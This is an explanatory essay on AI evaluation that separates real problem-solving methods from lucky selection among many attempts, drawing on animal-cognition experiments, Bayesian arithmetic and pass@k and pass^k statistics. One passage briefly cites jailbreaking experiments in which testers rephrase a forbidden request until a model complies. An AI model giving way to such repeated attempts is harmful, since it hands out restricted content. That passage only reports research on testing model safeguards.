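# Telling understanding from selection over many trials in tests of AI

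## Two explanations of a correct answer

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means giving it problems and judging from its answers what it can do. For language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the usual measure is the number of correct answers on a fixed set of problems, called a benchmark. A correct answer can come about in two ways, which look the same if you see only the answer. The model may have a method that works on problems of that kind, or someone may have run the model many times, got mostly wrong answers, and kept the one that was right.

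Suppose a researcher asks a model how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are multiples of 3 or 5, and the model correctly returns 467. The model may have a method. It counts the multiples of 3, adds the number of multiples of 5, and subtracts the number of multiples of 15, which were counted twice. A model with this method will do just as well with 7 and 11, or with numbers up to a million. If instead the model returned 300 assorted numbers and the researcher picked out 467, there is little reason to expect the model to answer the next question correctly.

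As a working definition, *understanding* means having a method that gives right answers across a kind of problem, not only on the instance observed. This definition doesn't require consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether it captures the ordinary meaning of the word. An *attempt*, or sample, is one independent run of a model on one problem. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two attempts at the same problem can end differently. The *success rate*, written p, is the probability that an attempt at a given problem succeeds. *Selection over trials* means making many attempts and keeping or reporting the ones that succeed. A *held-out test* uses problems that played no part in building, training or choosing the model.

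The value of p applies to one problem, while understanding concerns a whole kind of problem. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, similarly distinguishes measuring performance from measuring capability. For a system that navigates mazes, performance is the share of test mazes it solved, while a capability might be the largest maze it solves reliably. Changing the mix of easy and hard mazes changes the share but not the capability. Burden prefers capabilities because people evaluate systems to predict how they will do elsewhere, which is also why it matters whether a success came from a method or from a choice among attempts.

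Selection enters an evaluation in three places. The most obvious is among attempts at one problem, when a model writes a thousand candidate solutions and a program, a vote or a person accepts one of them. Selection also happens among versions of a model, when developers train many variants, compare their scores on a test and release the one with the highest score, which is then partly due to luck. The third place is among reported results, when a company or a researcher tries many problems and announces the ones that the model solved. Reports tend to leave out the *denominator*, the number of problems and attempts behind the successes.

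### How much one success is worth

Bayes' rule can be used to calculate the loss. The odds that a model understands after a success equal the odds beforehand times the probability of that success if the model understands, divided by its probability if the model is guessing. Suppose a model that understands succeeds on 90% of attempts and one that guesses succeeds on 1%. Success on a single attempt then favours understanding by 90 to 1. An observer who initially gave understanding a 10% probability should now give it 91%.

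If the model makes 300 attempts and the observer sees only the best, a guesser with a 1% chance of success per attempt fails all 300 with probability 0.99^300, or about 5%. It therefore has a success to show about 95% of the time. A solver with understanding, which succeeds on 90% of attempts, almost always has one. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1.05, so an observer who initially gave understanding a 10% probability should raise it only to about 10.5%. For n attempts, the ratio is [1 − (1 − 0.9)^n] / [1 − (1 − 0.01)^n], which falls quickly toward 1 as n grows.

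| Attempts, best one shown | Guesser has a success to show | Ratio in favour of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 90 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 |
| 100 | 63% | 1.6 |
| 300 | 95% | 1.05 |

If the researcher had reported all 300 attempts, they would have been far better evidence than a single run. Three successes in 300 would favour guessing by a factor with 290 digits, and 270 successes would settle the question in favour of understanding. The harm comes from reporting a success without the number of attempts. The arithmetic is the same if the 300 are versions of a model, or different problems of which a company announces only one.

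The example's 1% success rate for guessing is plausible for a multiple-choice question or a short numerical answer, but much less so for a long proof or a working program. If blind guessing succeeds once in a billion attempts, then 300 attempts, or even 300,000, are very unlikely to produce a success. A success is then strong evidence against guessing, even if somebody picked it out from many attempts. Selection explains a success well only where the guesser's success rate multiplied by the number of attempts is close to one or higher.

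### Cats, chimpanzees and the trap tube

Long before there were computers to test, psychologists who studied animals faced the problem of judging reported successes without knowing the number of attempts. Much of the early evidence for reasoning in animals consisted of stories about pets. Thorndike (1911), in *Animal Intelligence*, which reprints his 1898 monograph, complained that these stories left out the failures. "Dogs get lost hundreds of times and no one ever notices it," he wrote, but everyone hears about the one that finds its way from Brooklyn to Yonkers.

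Thorndike replaced the stories with puzzle boxes. He shut a hungry cat in a crate, with food in sight outside and a door that opened if the cat pulled a wire loop, turned a button, pressed a lever or did some other simple thing. He put the same cat back repeatedly, timed each escape, and recorded the trials on which it never got out. Cat 12, in a box with a loop at the front, took 160 seconds to escape the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15. On the last five of its 24 trials, it took between 6 and 10 seconds.

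In Thorndike's account, a confined cat claws and bites at everything, hits the loop by accident, and slowly drops the movements that don't work: "From among these movements one is selected by success." A cat that saw what the loop did on its first escape would presumably have gone straight to it from then on, but Cat 12 took three times as long on its third trial as on its second. Thorndike recorded every trial, so his results did not rest on a single lucky escape or leave out failures. He also let some cats out of a box whenever they licked themselves. They learned to do this too, although licking has no mechanical connection with a door, so a fast escape alone does not show that a cat understands how its box works.

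Trial and error left cat 12 with something that worked reliably in that box, so selection and method are not strict opposites here. But a curve of escape times from one box contains little information about how widely it would work beyond that box.

Köhler (1925), in *The Mentality of Apes*, thought the boxes unfair because the cats could often see only one end of the mechanism, and no animal can use its intelligence on parts it cannot see. In his own experiments, run mostly in the first half of 1914 at a research station on Tenerife, an obstacle or a gap blocked the direct way to a piece of fruit but left an indirect way open, and the chimpanzee could see the whole scene. Köhler knew that an animal might find the indirect way by chance, so he used the form of its behaviour to tell the difference. He described a genuine solution as one continuous movement, often after a pause, and a chance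 solution as a series of separate starts that together happen to make the right path. He saw both in succession in hens behind a wire fence, which zigzagged in front of the food until one happened to reach a good spot and ran round from there in a single curve.

Köhler's most instructive case is Sultan, a male chimpanzee with two hollow bamboo rods, neither long enough to reach the fruit outside his cage. The thinner rod fitted into the end of the thicker one. Sultan failed to get the fruit for over an hour, even after Köhler put a finger into the opening of one rod as a hint, and Köhler ended the test. According to the keeper who stayed behind, within five minutes Sultan was playing with the rods, happened to hold them end to end, pushed one into the other, ran to the bars and began to pull in a banana.

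Taken alone, that is a lucky attempt after a long run of failures. Köhler's case for insight rests on what Sultan did afterwards. The next day he joined the rods after a few seconds. Given three tubes and a more distant target, he made a triple rod. Once, when the wide tube was closed at both ends, he raised the thin tube to join them, stopped, looked at the far end of the wide tube and dropped both. When Köhler plugged a tube with a block of wood, Sultan pulled out the block. An animal that was only repeating a movement that had succeeded by chance would not have adjusted it in this way.

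Still, the evidence has weaknesses, some of which Thorndike had already named. Köhler had nine chimpanzees, whose earlier lives he mostly did not know, and he remarks that they were constantly poking straws into holes. Only the keeper saw the decisive moment. Whether a movement counts as smooth or as a series of starts depends on the observer's judgment. After the most impressive trial, in which Sultan gnawed a board until it fitted into a tube, Köhler admits that he "could not guarantee that each repetition" would go so well.

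Later researchers wanted a test that did not depend on an observer's impression. Capuchin monkeys had learned to push food out of a clear tube with a stick, but *Tool Use in Capuchin Monkeys* (Visalberghi and Trinca, 1989) reported that in harder versions of the task they always succeeded eventually but kept making errors. Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994), in *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys*, therefore added a hole to the tube with a small trap beneath it. A monkey that put the stick in at the wrong end pushed the food into the trap. Four monkeys had 140 trials each. Three stayed at chance, and the fourth succeeded in 95% of the last 60.

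Further tests showed that the fourth monkey was following a rule of putting the stick in at the end farther from the food. That rule is always right when the trap is in the middle of the tube and the food is beside it, so anyone who saw only those 60 trials would have credited the monkey with knowing what a trap does. When the researchers turned the tube over, so that the trap sat harmlessly on top, the monkey still avoided it. Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, explain why this inverted-tube control persuaded fewer people than it might have. Avoiding a harmless trap has no downside, so an animal that does it has made no mistake. Adult humans, who know what a hole does, show much the same habit. And an animal that stops avoiding the trap may just see the inverted tube as a new tube.

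Chimpanzees did somewhat better. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees* (Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi, 1995), two of the chimpanzees tested learned the task, and a further experiment excluded the distance rule. But according to the review *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*, they could still have succeeded with another simple rule, which was to always push the food away from the trap.

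Seed, Tebbich and colleagues (2006), in *Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks*, built the control into the task. They gave rooks, birds of the crow family that do not usually use tools in the wild, a tube with two traps. A black disc closed the bottom of the real trap, so food stayed in it. The other trap was harmless because either a disc covered its top and the food slid across, or it had no disc and the food dropped out underneath, where the bird could take it. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, report that seven of eight birds learned to avoid the real trap within 30 to 140 trials, and that all seven coped immediately when the experimenters swapped one harmless trap for the other.

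A bird could have done all of this by avoiding a disc at the bottom. So the experimenters removed the real trap and put the two harmless ones side by side. In one version, bungs blocked the ends of the tube, so the food could only drop out below, and the bird had to pull it away from the trap with the disc on top. In the other, the tube lay on the shelf so nothing could drop out, and the bird had to pull the food towards that disc and across it. The bird therefore had to respond to the same disc in opposite ways. Six birds had 20 trials on each version and performed at chance on both. One female solved both.

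One success among seven birds is a selected result, so the arithmetic of the 300 attempts applies to it. Suppose passing required 15 correct choices out of 20, which a guessing bird manages about 2% of the time. With a single transfer test, at least one of seven guessers would pass in about 14% of experiments. With two tests, at least one would pass both in about 0.3%. Luck is therefore a poor explanation of the female's result, and so is any rule tied to a single visual cue. Seed and colleagues called the result suggestive, but allowed that she might have abstracted a rule without understanding the forces at work.

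### Where the two explanations part

One prediction from these experiments, which can apply to any solver, is that a solver with a suitable method can succeed before it gets any feedback on the task, while one that depends on trial and error should start at the guessing rate. Martin-Ordas and Call tested this with 31 apes. They hid food under one of two upturned cups and slid the cups sideways, one across an open hole and the other across a hole with a transparent cover. Nothing fell, so the food had to be under the cup that crossed the cover. The apes chose that cup more often than chance from the first trial. They did not do so when both holes were covered during the sliding and the experimenter opened one only afterwards, although they saw the same scene when they chose.

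A slow start is weaker evidence of understanding than a quick one, as Sultan's lost hour shows. Testers also have to pool first attempts by different animals, because any single success may be luck. In tests of AI, the model may have seen a problem in training even if the problem is new to the tester. Held-out tests are meant to prevent this.

Understanding also predicts transfer. A method for a kind of problem should still work after changes that leave the kind alone, such as a different tube, colour or set of numbers, whereas a rule that survived because it happened to work on the original cases may not. Transfer has been the main test in this research. Its errors are mostly failures to detect understanding, because a subject that understands the problem can still fail for other reasons. Seed, Hanus and Call describe a test in which chimpanzees had to pull one of two rakes, already in position,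 to bring in food without dragging it into a trap. The chimpanzees chose at chance over the first ten trials. When they had one rake and could place it themselves, 80% raked from the correct side on the first trial. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap tube task*, found three apes that avoided a trap only when it worked, as understanding would predict, but all three failed when they had to push the food instead of raking it.

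The two explanations are easiest to tell apart when a learned cue points to the wrong answer. A solver that relies on the cue then does worse than chance, while a solver with the right method does as well as before. Moving the trap off centre makes the distance rule misleading, and the rooks' second pair of tests made the black disc misleading. However, the experimenter has to think of the cue first. Each control excludes only the rules that somebody anticipated, which is why the trap tube went through so many versions.

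Seed, Hanus and Call also report the reverse control, which keeps the cue but removes the reason for it. Chimpanzees and bonobos could pull one of two strings to get food, but one string had a gap in the middle. Eight of the twelve apes learned to choose the intact string. The experimenters then hid the middle of the strings under a lid and stuck an intact and a broken piece of string on top, in matching positions. The visual information was nearly identical and just as reliable, but no ape learned to use it in 100 trials. If the eight had only been associating the sight of a gap with getting no food, the lid should have made little difference.

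### Controls for machines

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2026), in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, argues that tests of AI need the same controls. She complains that most studies report only accuracy on a benchmark and don't examine how else the system could have produced the right answers. One of her six principles for evaluation is to design control experiments that test for alternative strategies. She considers this perhaps the most important of the six and says it is largely ignored in AI.

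Her opening case is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that answered arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. Hans also performed when his trainer was absent, which seemed to rule out a trick by the trainer, and in 1904 an official inquiry pronounced his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. He had been reading small changes in the questioner's expression, which Pfungst could not suppress in himself even when he tried. Hans succeeded often and not by luck, so repeating the original test any number of times would have confirmed his successes without exposing his strategy, which became apparent only when Pfungst removed the cue.

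Mitchell's other case is less tidy but perhaps better illustrates what she is asking for. In 2007 researchers showed infants a puppet show in which a wooden shape struggled up a hill while one character helped it up and another pushed it down. Infants almost always reached for the helper, which the researchers interpreted as an early preference for kind behaviour. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the hindering scenes, infants preferred the hinderer, and when the climber bounced in both, they showed no preference. The first group replied in 2015 that the new puppet show had obscured what the climber was trying to do. A replication across 37 laboratories, published in 2024, found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell is interested in how people in this field expect to spend years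 attacking one another's explanations, and she takes no side on infants.

For AI, Mitchell draws on her own group's work, which tested several models, including OpenAI's o3, on puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. A pre-release version of o3 had scored 87.5% on a well-known benchmark of this type. Mitchell and her colleagues asked for the rule as well as the grid. When the models' grids were right, the rules they stated were the intended ones about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In one case, o3 stated a rule that did not fit the examples but gave the correct grid by chance, which would count as a success if only the grids were scored. The stated rules nearly always matched the grids the models produced, right or wrong. This is some reason to believe the rules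 reflected how the models reached their answers, though Mitchell treats them as only a first approximation.

Those models have since been replaced, so the percentages are out of date. This is awkward for her proposal. Infants did not change during the 17 years of the dispute about them, but a control experiment on a language model may be out of date before anyone has replied to it. Controls are therefore worth having only if a tester can rerun them on the next model without redesigning them. Controls can also count in a model's favor. When Mitchell's group supplied the puzzles as images, the models sometimes stated the intended rule but got the grid wrong because they misjudged its dimensions, so a score based on grids alone understated their ability.

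AI testers have one advantage over Thorndike. Every trial changed his cats, so he could never repeat an animal's first attempt. A language model with fixed weights and no memory between runs starts each attempt from the same state, so anyone with access can give it the same problem a thousand times and measure its success rate directly.

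## What one success in many attempts shows

Suppose a tester runs a model k times on one problem, and each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The average of this probability over a benchmark's problems is *pass@k*, sometimes called coverage. The formula holds whatever the source of p, so it applies equally to the guesser in the first section.

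Two models with the same average score can solve very different numbers of problems when given many attempts. Suppose both score 10% with one attempt per problem. One solves the same tenth of the problems every time and never solves the rest, while the other has a one in ten chance of solving each problem on any attempt. If one success in 100 attempts counts as solving a problem, a measure called pass@100, the first model still scores 10% and the second scores over 99.9%. Testers can't work out pass@100 from an ordinary benchmark score, so they have to run each problem many times.

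### Estimating pass@k

The obvious procedure is to make exactly k attempts at each problem and report the share of problems with a success. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's program-writing model Codex, rejected this because the result varies too much from run to run. They made n = 200 attempts at each problem and counted the successes, c. For each k up to 100 they then calculated what share of all possible sets of k attempts would have contained no success:

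pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over problems,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

If 2 of 10 attempts succeed and k is 3, the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or 0.53, because 56 of the 120 ways to choose three attempts include only failures. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into the first formula instead would give 1 − 0.8³, or 0.49.

The first estimate is right on average and the second is too low. The ten attempts are independent, so any set of three has probability (1 − p)³ of containing only failures, and the fraction of sets that contain only failures equals (1 − p)³ on average. The shortcut amounts to drawing three attempts with replacement, which lets the same failure count more than once. The error is small here but grows when successes are rare. With 100 attempts at a problem whose true success rate is 1%, pass@100 is 63%, and the shortcut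 gives about 47% on average.

Neither calculation is precise when it rests on a single success. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, the best estimate of p is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.003% to 0.56%. The chance of a success in the next 100 attempts could then be anything from 0.3% to 43%.

### From Codex to ten thousand attempts

Chen and colleagues tested Codex on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems that they wrote by hand so that solutions would not already be in the training data. Each problem came with several unit tests, which run a program and check whether its output is correct. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt, 46.8% with ten and 72.3% with a hundred. If every problem had a success rate of 28.8%, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them, but the rates varied widely. Codex succeeded in 90% of its attempts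 to write a program that adds one to every number in a list, but in only 0.5% of its attempts to write one that unscrambles text whose letters have been rearranged in groups of three.

Pass@k also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often a language model picks a less likely word. For a mid-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, since varied attempts help when only one has to work. Reported pass@1 and pass@100 scores may therefore come from the same model at different temperatures.

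Three years later, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem in *Large Language Monkeys*. The title alludes to the idea that monkeys typing for unlimited time would eventually produce any text. Their tests included MATH (fairly hard school mathematics problems), CodeContests (competitive programming problems) and SWE-bench Lite (real faults to fix in published software).

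| Model | Test | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex-12B | HumanEval | 28.8% | 72.3% (100) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250) |
| Gemma-2B | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| Pythia, all eight sizes | CodeContests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

With 250 attempts, a weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system of the time, which solved 43% in one attempt. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that almost never solves a MATH problem in a single attempt, solved more than half of them when given enough attempts. These models are long obsolete, but their results still raise the question of whether even very small models have a good deal of hidden mathematical ability, or whether many attempts simply produce some correct answers by chance.

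### Why the curves rise so slowly

Brown and colleagues found that coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts, k. On most tests, the curve exp(−a·k^(−b)) fitted it fairly well, where a and b are positive numbers that depend on the model and the test. Once coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems therefore falls roughly as a power law, k^(−b), so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share by about the same factor.

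This power law is odd because it appears only in the average over problems, not in the results for any individual problem. If p is the chance of solving a problem on one attempt, the chance that it is still unsolved after k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on the Pythia results for 128 MATH problems and found the exponential fall on each one.

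Their explanation is that the problems have very different success rates, with many close to zero. Write f(p) for the density of success rates across the benchmark. The share of problems still unsolved after k attempts is then

U(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp.

If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, f(p) is 1 and the integral is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law. The last column of the table shows this case, and the others show single problems.

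| Attempts | Unsolved, p = 0.5 | Unsolved, p = 0.1 | Unsolved, p = 0.01 | Unsolved share, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% | 99% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% | 9% |
| 100 | about 0 | 0.003% | 37% | 1% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.004% | 0.1% |

After k attempts at each problem, the problems still unsolved are mostly those with a success rate per attempt below about 1/k. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about one problem in k has a rate that low, so the unsolved share falls roughly as 1/k.

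The general case takes two more steps. For large k only very small values of p matter, and there (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C·p^(b−1), for some constants C and b. Then

U(k) ≈ C ∫ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a constant once b is fixed. A small b means that more of the problems crowd near zero and that the curve rises more slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse under mild conditions, so a power law in the average implies a density of this form near zero.

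Their account also explains an exception. In experiments on jailbreaking, where testers vary a forbidden request until a model complies, the average failure rate for one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, fell faster than any power law as attempts increased. Every request had worked within the permitted number of attempts, so none had a success rate close enough to zero to slow the fall.

The derivation does not depend on how the model finds its answers. A program that guessed numbers at random, with small ones more likely, would also have a different success rate on each problem and could produce a similar curve. Problems that a model first solves at around the ten-thousandth attempt have success rates of roughly one in 10,000, and at that rate a lucky guess is a serious alternative to any other explanation.

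### How much of the gain is guessing

In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2024) measured how well guessing alone would do on the MATH benchmark. MATH is usually scored only on the final answer, and the same answers recur across problems. The researchers therefore ranked the answers to the benchmark's training problems from most to least common and used the first k as k attempts at every test problem, without using the question itself. They tested this method on the same 128 test problems that Brown and colleagues had used.

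With 1,000 entries, the list contained the right answer to 73% of the problems. Pythia-160M reached only 57%, with ten times as many attempts. Every Pythia model did worse than the list, including one 75 times larger than Pythia-160M. This evidence suggests that the apparent mathematical ability of very small models comes mostly from how the test works.

To compare models, Yona and colleagues calculated how much of the room above the guesser a model fills:

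(model's coverage − guesser's coverage) / (1 − guesser's coverage).

A model scores zero if it does as well as the list and below zero if it does worse. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a much stronger model than any Pythia, solved 97% of the problems with 1,000 attempts. Its score is (0.97 − 0.73)/(1 − 0.73), or 0.89, which guessing from a list of common answers does not explain.

They also tried a mixture, in which the model makes the first ten attempts and the list supplies the other 990. With Llama-3-70B-Instruct, this solved 91%. They suggest from such results that a model either knows the answer or can do little better than informed guessing. That seems too strong for this case, because going from 91% to 97% means solving two-thirds of the problems the mixture missed, and those were presumably the hard ones. Still, most of the gain from 1,000 attempts was available from ten.

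The guesser did even better on a second test, EntityQuestions, which asks for facts about people, places and other things. Here it used a separate list for each type of question, so it answered a question about somebody's occupation, for example, with common occupations. With enough attempts, the lists beat the models, which included Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the mixture beat both. Some types of question had few possible answers, and the models did poorly on them.

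The comparison is slightly unfair to the models. The list never repeats an entry, but a model may give the same wrong answer hundreds of times in 1,000 attempts. A model that reasons carefully from one mistaken assumption could therefore score below the list even if it never guessed. A low score relative to the baseline is a reason to examine the model's reasoning. Yona and colleagues did this for ten correct answers from Pythia-12B and found that the reasoning was wrong in nine. In one problem, about two cyclists who set out towards each other from houses 13 miles apart, the model multiplied 2 by 5 for no visible reason, derived the equation 10 = 4x, concluded that x was 5, and was marked correct.

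Brown and colleagues had made a similar check with nearly the opposite result. They read 105 correct solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to problems from GSM8K, a test of primary-school arithmetic, and judged the reasoning valid in 96. Nearly all of the reasoning was valid even on problems that the model solved in no more than a tenth of its attempts. The two results do not contradict each other, because the samples are small and come from different models and tests. Coverage counts a rare success whether the model used a sound method that it seldom completes without error or reached the right number through invalid reasoning.

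The GSM8K data also contain an accidental control, because the answer key was wrong for one of the 128 problems. Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave the key's answer in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only problem it never "solved". The smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave that answer at least three times. Those attempts count as successes in its coverage, although a correct solution could not have led to that answer.

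Guessing from a list has almost no chance of producing a working program, and the last row of the table of models is consistent with this. The same Pythia models that gained so much on MATH solved no CodeContests problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of code in Pythia's training data, which may well be true too.

### Answers that nobody would guess

A benchmark can reduce the problem by asking for answers that are hard to guess. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of several hundred research-level mathematics problems, is designed this way. In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) call the answers "guessproof", meaning that they are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a solver should have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics. Reviewers check each problem for this property and for shortcuts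 that avoid the intended reasoning. A program can still mark the answers, because each is an exact number or an object that it can compare with the solution.

With one attempt per problem, a 1% limit is ample, because guessing could add at most about one percentage point to the score. When the benchmark appeared in November 2024, none of the six models that Epoch AI tested solved more than 2% of the problems, so even those few successes were open to doubt. Benjamin Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn't overhyped* that models had reached 94% by September 2026, a score too high to be explained by luck.

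The 1% limit is not enough when there are many attempts, since the guesser in the first section had exactly that success rate. To keep the total chance of a lucky hit below 1% over 1,000 attempts, the chance per guess has to be below one in 100,000. Many answers that are large numbers will easily meet that requirement, since their chance of being guessed can be far below 1%. But the requirement depends on the number of attempts, k, and a benchmark's designers don't know how many later testers will make.

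The percentage also leaves unclear what counts as a guess. A blind guess at a ten-digit number is almost certain to fail, but a model that works out the first few cases, spots a pattern and extrapolates without proof may get the number exactly right. Besiroglu and colleagues say reviewers check that such pattern matching "generally cannot" replace understanding. The reviewers' judgment covers only the shortcuts they could think of, a weakness it shares with the trap-tube experiments.

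### When every attempt fails

A model that fails every attempt at a problem may still be able to solve it. If it fails 128 times in a row, the data rule out, at the usual 95% level, only success rates above about 2.3%. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time, and it would have a 72% chance of at least one success in the next 128.

Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, wanted very hard problems on which to test a new method. They selected 1,000 problems from the mathematics collection DeepMath that the model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had failed to solve in all 128 attempts. When the model made 128 new attempts at each, with nothing changed, it solved 19.0% of the problems. To check this result, they ran another 1,280 attempts per problem and got 19.5%. On a second collection, Omni-MATH 2, filtered in the same way, the figure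 was 11.3%.

Selection over trials also works in reverse. The problems with no successes include many on which the model was merely unlucky, and it will solve some of these with more attempts. The effect is large because many problems have success rates near zero. If the unsolved share falls as k^(−b), where k is the number of attempts, doubling the attempts from 128 to 256 should solve a fraction 1 − 2^(−b) of the problems left at 128. A b of about 0.3 would give the observed 19%.

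The result establishes that zero successes in 128 attempts doesn't show that a model's success rate is zero, but it is weaker evidence that the model has a method for a fifth of these problems. The average success rate per attempt was 0.23%. The researchers used the same Qwen model to decide whether an answer matched the key, and a judge that wrongly accepted one answer in a thousand would account for a large part of that rate. They also scored only final answers, so some of the 19% of problems counted as solved may be lucky guesses of the kind that *Keep Guessing?* describes.

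A success rate also depends on the prompt. Labiad and colleagues trained a small model to write up to ten hints for each problem, then divided the 128 attempts among the hints. The larger model, which was unchanged, solved 39.2% of the problems instead of 19.0%. One problem asked for the number of ways to share 25 identical balls among five jugglers if nobody may hold more than seven. Before training, the small model gave hints such as using the multinomial theorem, and the larger model did not solve the problem. After training, the small model suggested writing 1 + x + x² + … + x⁷ for one juggler and raising this to the fifth power, and the larger model found the answer, 926.

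Hints meant for a different problem produced a score of 23.9%, about the same as generic advice such as "work backwards", so most of the gain came from the hints' content. Only 0.44% of the hints gave away the answer, but a hint that names the right construction still supplies part of the solution. The 39.2% score therefore measures the two models together, not just the one that wrote out the solutions.

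Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Hard or Just Unreached?*, argue that repeated sampling has a blind spot that more attempts would not remove. They gave four small open models 1,000 problems from each of three benchmarks and made six ordinary attempts at each problem. For problems with no success, they made six more runs without random sampling. One run used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. In the other five, they replaced part of the model's internal state at the last word of the question with artificial values, such as zeros or random numbers, and then let the model continue greedily. On the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, the six runs together solved between 10.3% and 22.9% of the problems that sampling had missed.

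Five of the six runs altered the model. The sixth, greedy decoding, left it unmodified and solved at most 6% of the missed mathematics problems. The result therefore does not show that a better way of choosing words finds solutions that sampling cannot. Zhou and colleagues say that overwriting the internal state is not a decoding method, and they do not claim that the unmodified model would reach these answers.

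The more basic difficulty is that six attempts are few, and another six ordinary attempts would also have solved some of the missed problems. The experiment did not include this control, but other figures in the paper come close to it. Llama-3.1-8B left 51 GSM8K problems unsolved after six attempts. Two more ordinary attempts solved nine of them, while all six deterministic runs together solved ten. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, Mistral-Nemo left 322 problems unsolved. Three more ordinary attempts solved 45 of them, while three deterministic runs solved 55. When the researchers replaced one ordinary attempt with one altered run, keeping the total the same, the number of unsolved problems fell by an average of 1.66 in 1,000.

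Varying the attempts in a different way may therefore help a little, but most of the blind spot looks like the ordinary result of stopping at six attempts. One of the paper's three worked examples is also weak evidence for the recovered solutions. It asks for the difference between two hourly wages of roughly $10 to $12, the answer key gives $20, and two of the altered runs count as successes because they produced that number.

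### What a pass@k score supports

Brown and colleagues point out that, with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text some probability will solve every problem. Saying that a model can solve a problem therefore means little without the number of attempts. A problem with success rate p takes an average of 1/p attempts to solve, so rates of one in 10,000 and one in two describe very different abilities, even if both problems count as solved in a table of pass@10,000.

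Selection can multiply the chance of a success by at most the number of attempts, so it explains short numerical answers much better than working programs. Random typing on 50 keys has about one chance in 10^170 of producing a particular program of 100 characters. Even with 10,000 attempts and a billion acceptable programs, the chance of success would be negligible.

When Gemma-2B wrote a correct program for a contest problem once in several thousand attempts, it was doing something very different from typing at random. But it did not necessarily have a method for solving such problems. It may have reproduced a program from its training data or tried a stock pattern that happened to fit. Random typing is also too weak a baseline. A fair comparison would be with a guesser that knows what contest programs usually look like, but the lists of common answers in *Keep Guessing?* do not carry over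 to programs.

A high pass@k, if it is well above the guessing baseline, supports the claim that the model can find solutions within k attempts. The claim holds for the prompt and settings tested, and it is useful only if someone or something can recognise the right attempt. A high pass@k does not show understanding in the working sense, because a model with a method that works across a kind of problem should succeed on most attempts, and pass@k gives full credit for one success. Testers who want to measure reliability need pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

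Some purposes only require that one of several attempts succeeds at an acceptable cost. In 2024, Brown and colleagues compared one attempt per problem on SWE-bench Lite by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading models, with five attempts by the cheaper DeepSeek model, using the same supporting software. GPT-4o solved 24.0% of the problems for $39 in total, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and DeepSeek solved 29.6% for $10.80. A company with unit tests good enough to identify the correct attempts would have had good reason to buy DeepSeek's five, even if it thought another model understood programming better.

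## Success on every attempt

For a problem with success rate p, all k attempts succeed with probability p^k. Pass^k is the average of this probability over a benchmark's problems. A problem earns no credit if any of the k attempts fails.

Suppose two models both average 50% on a benchmark. The first always solves half of the problems and never solves the others. The second has a 50% chance of solving any problem on each attempt. With eight attempts per problem, the first model scores 50% on both pass@8 and pass^8. The second scores 99.6% on pass@8 (1 − 0.5^8) and 0.4% on pass^8 (0.5^8). If the problems were yes-or-no questions, guessing by coin toss would produce the same scores as the second model.

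For a given average success rate, pass^k is lowest when p is the same on every problem and rises as the successes concentrate on problems that the model always solves. Pass@k is highest when p is uniform and falls as the successes concentrate. When k is large, pass^k roughly counts the problems on which the model fails less than once in k attempts. Lucky guesses also add almost nothing to pass^k, as long as they are independent. The guesser from the first section, with a 1% success rate, would have one chance in 10^16 of succeeding eight times in a row.

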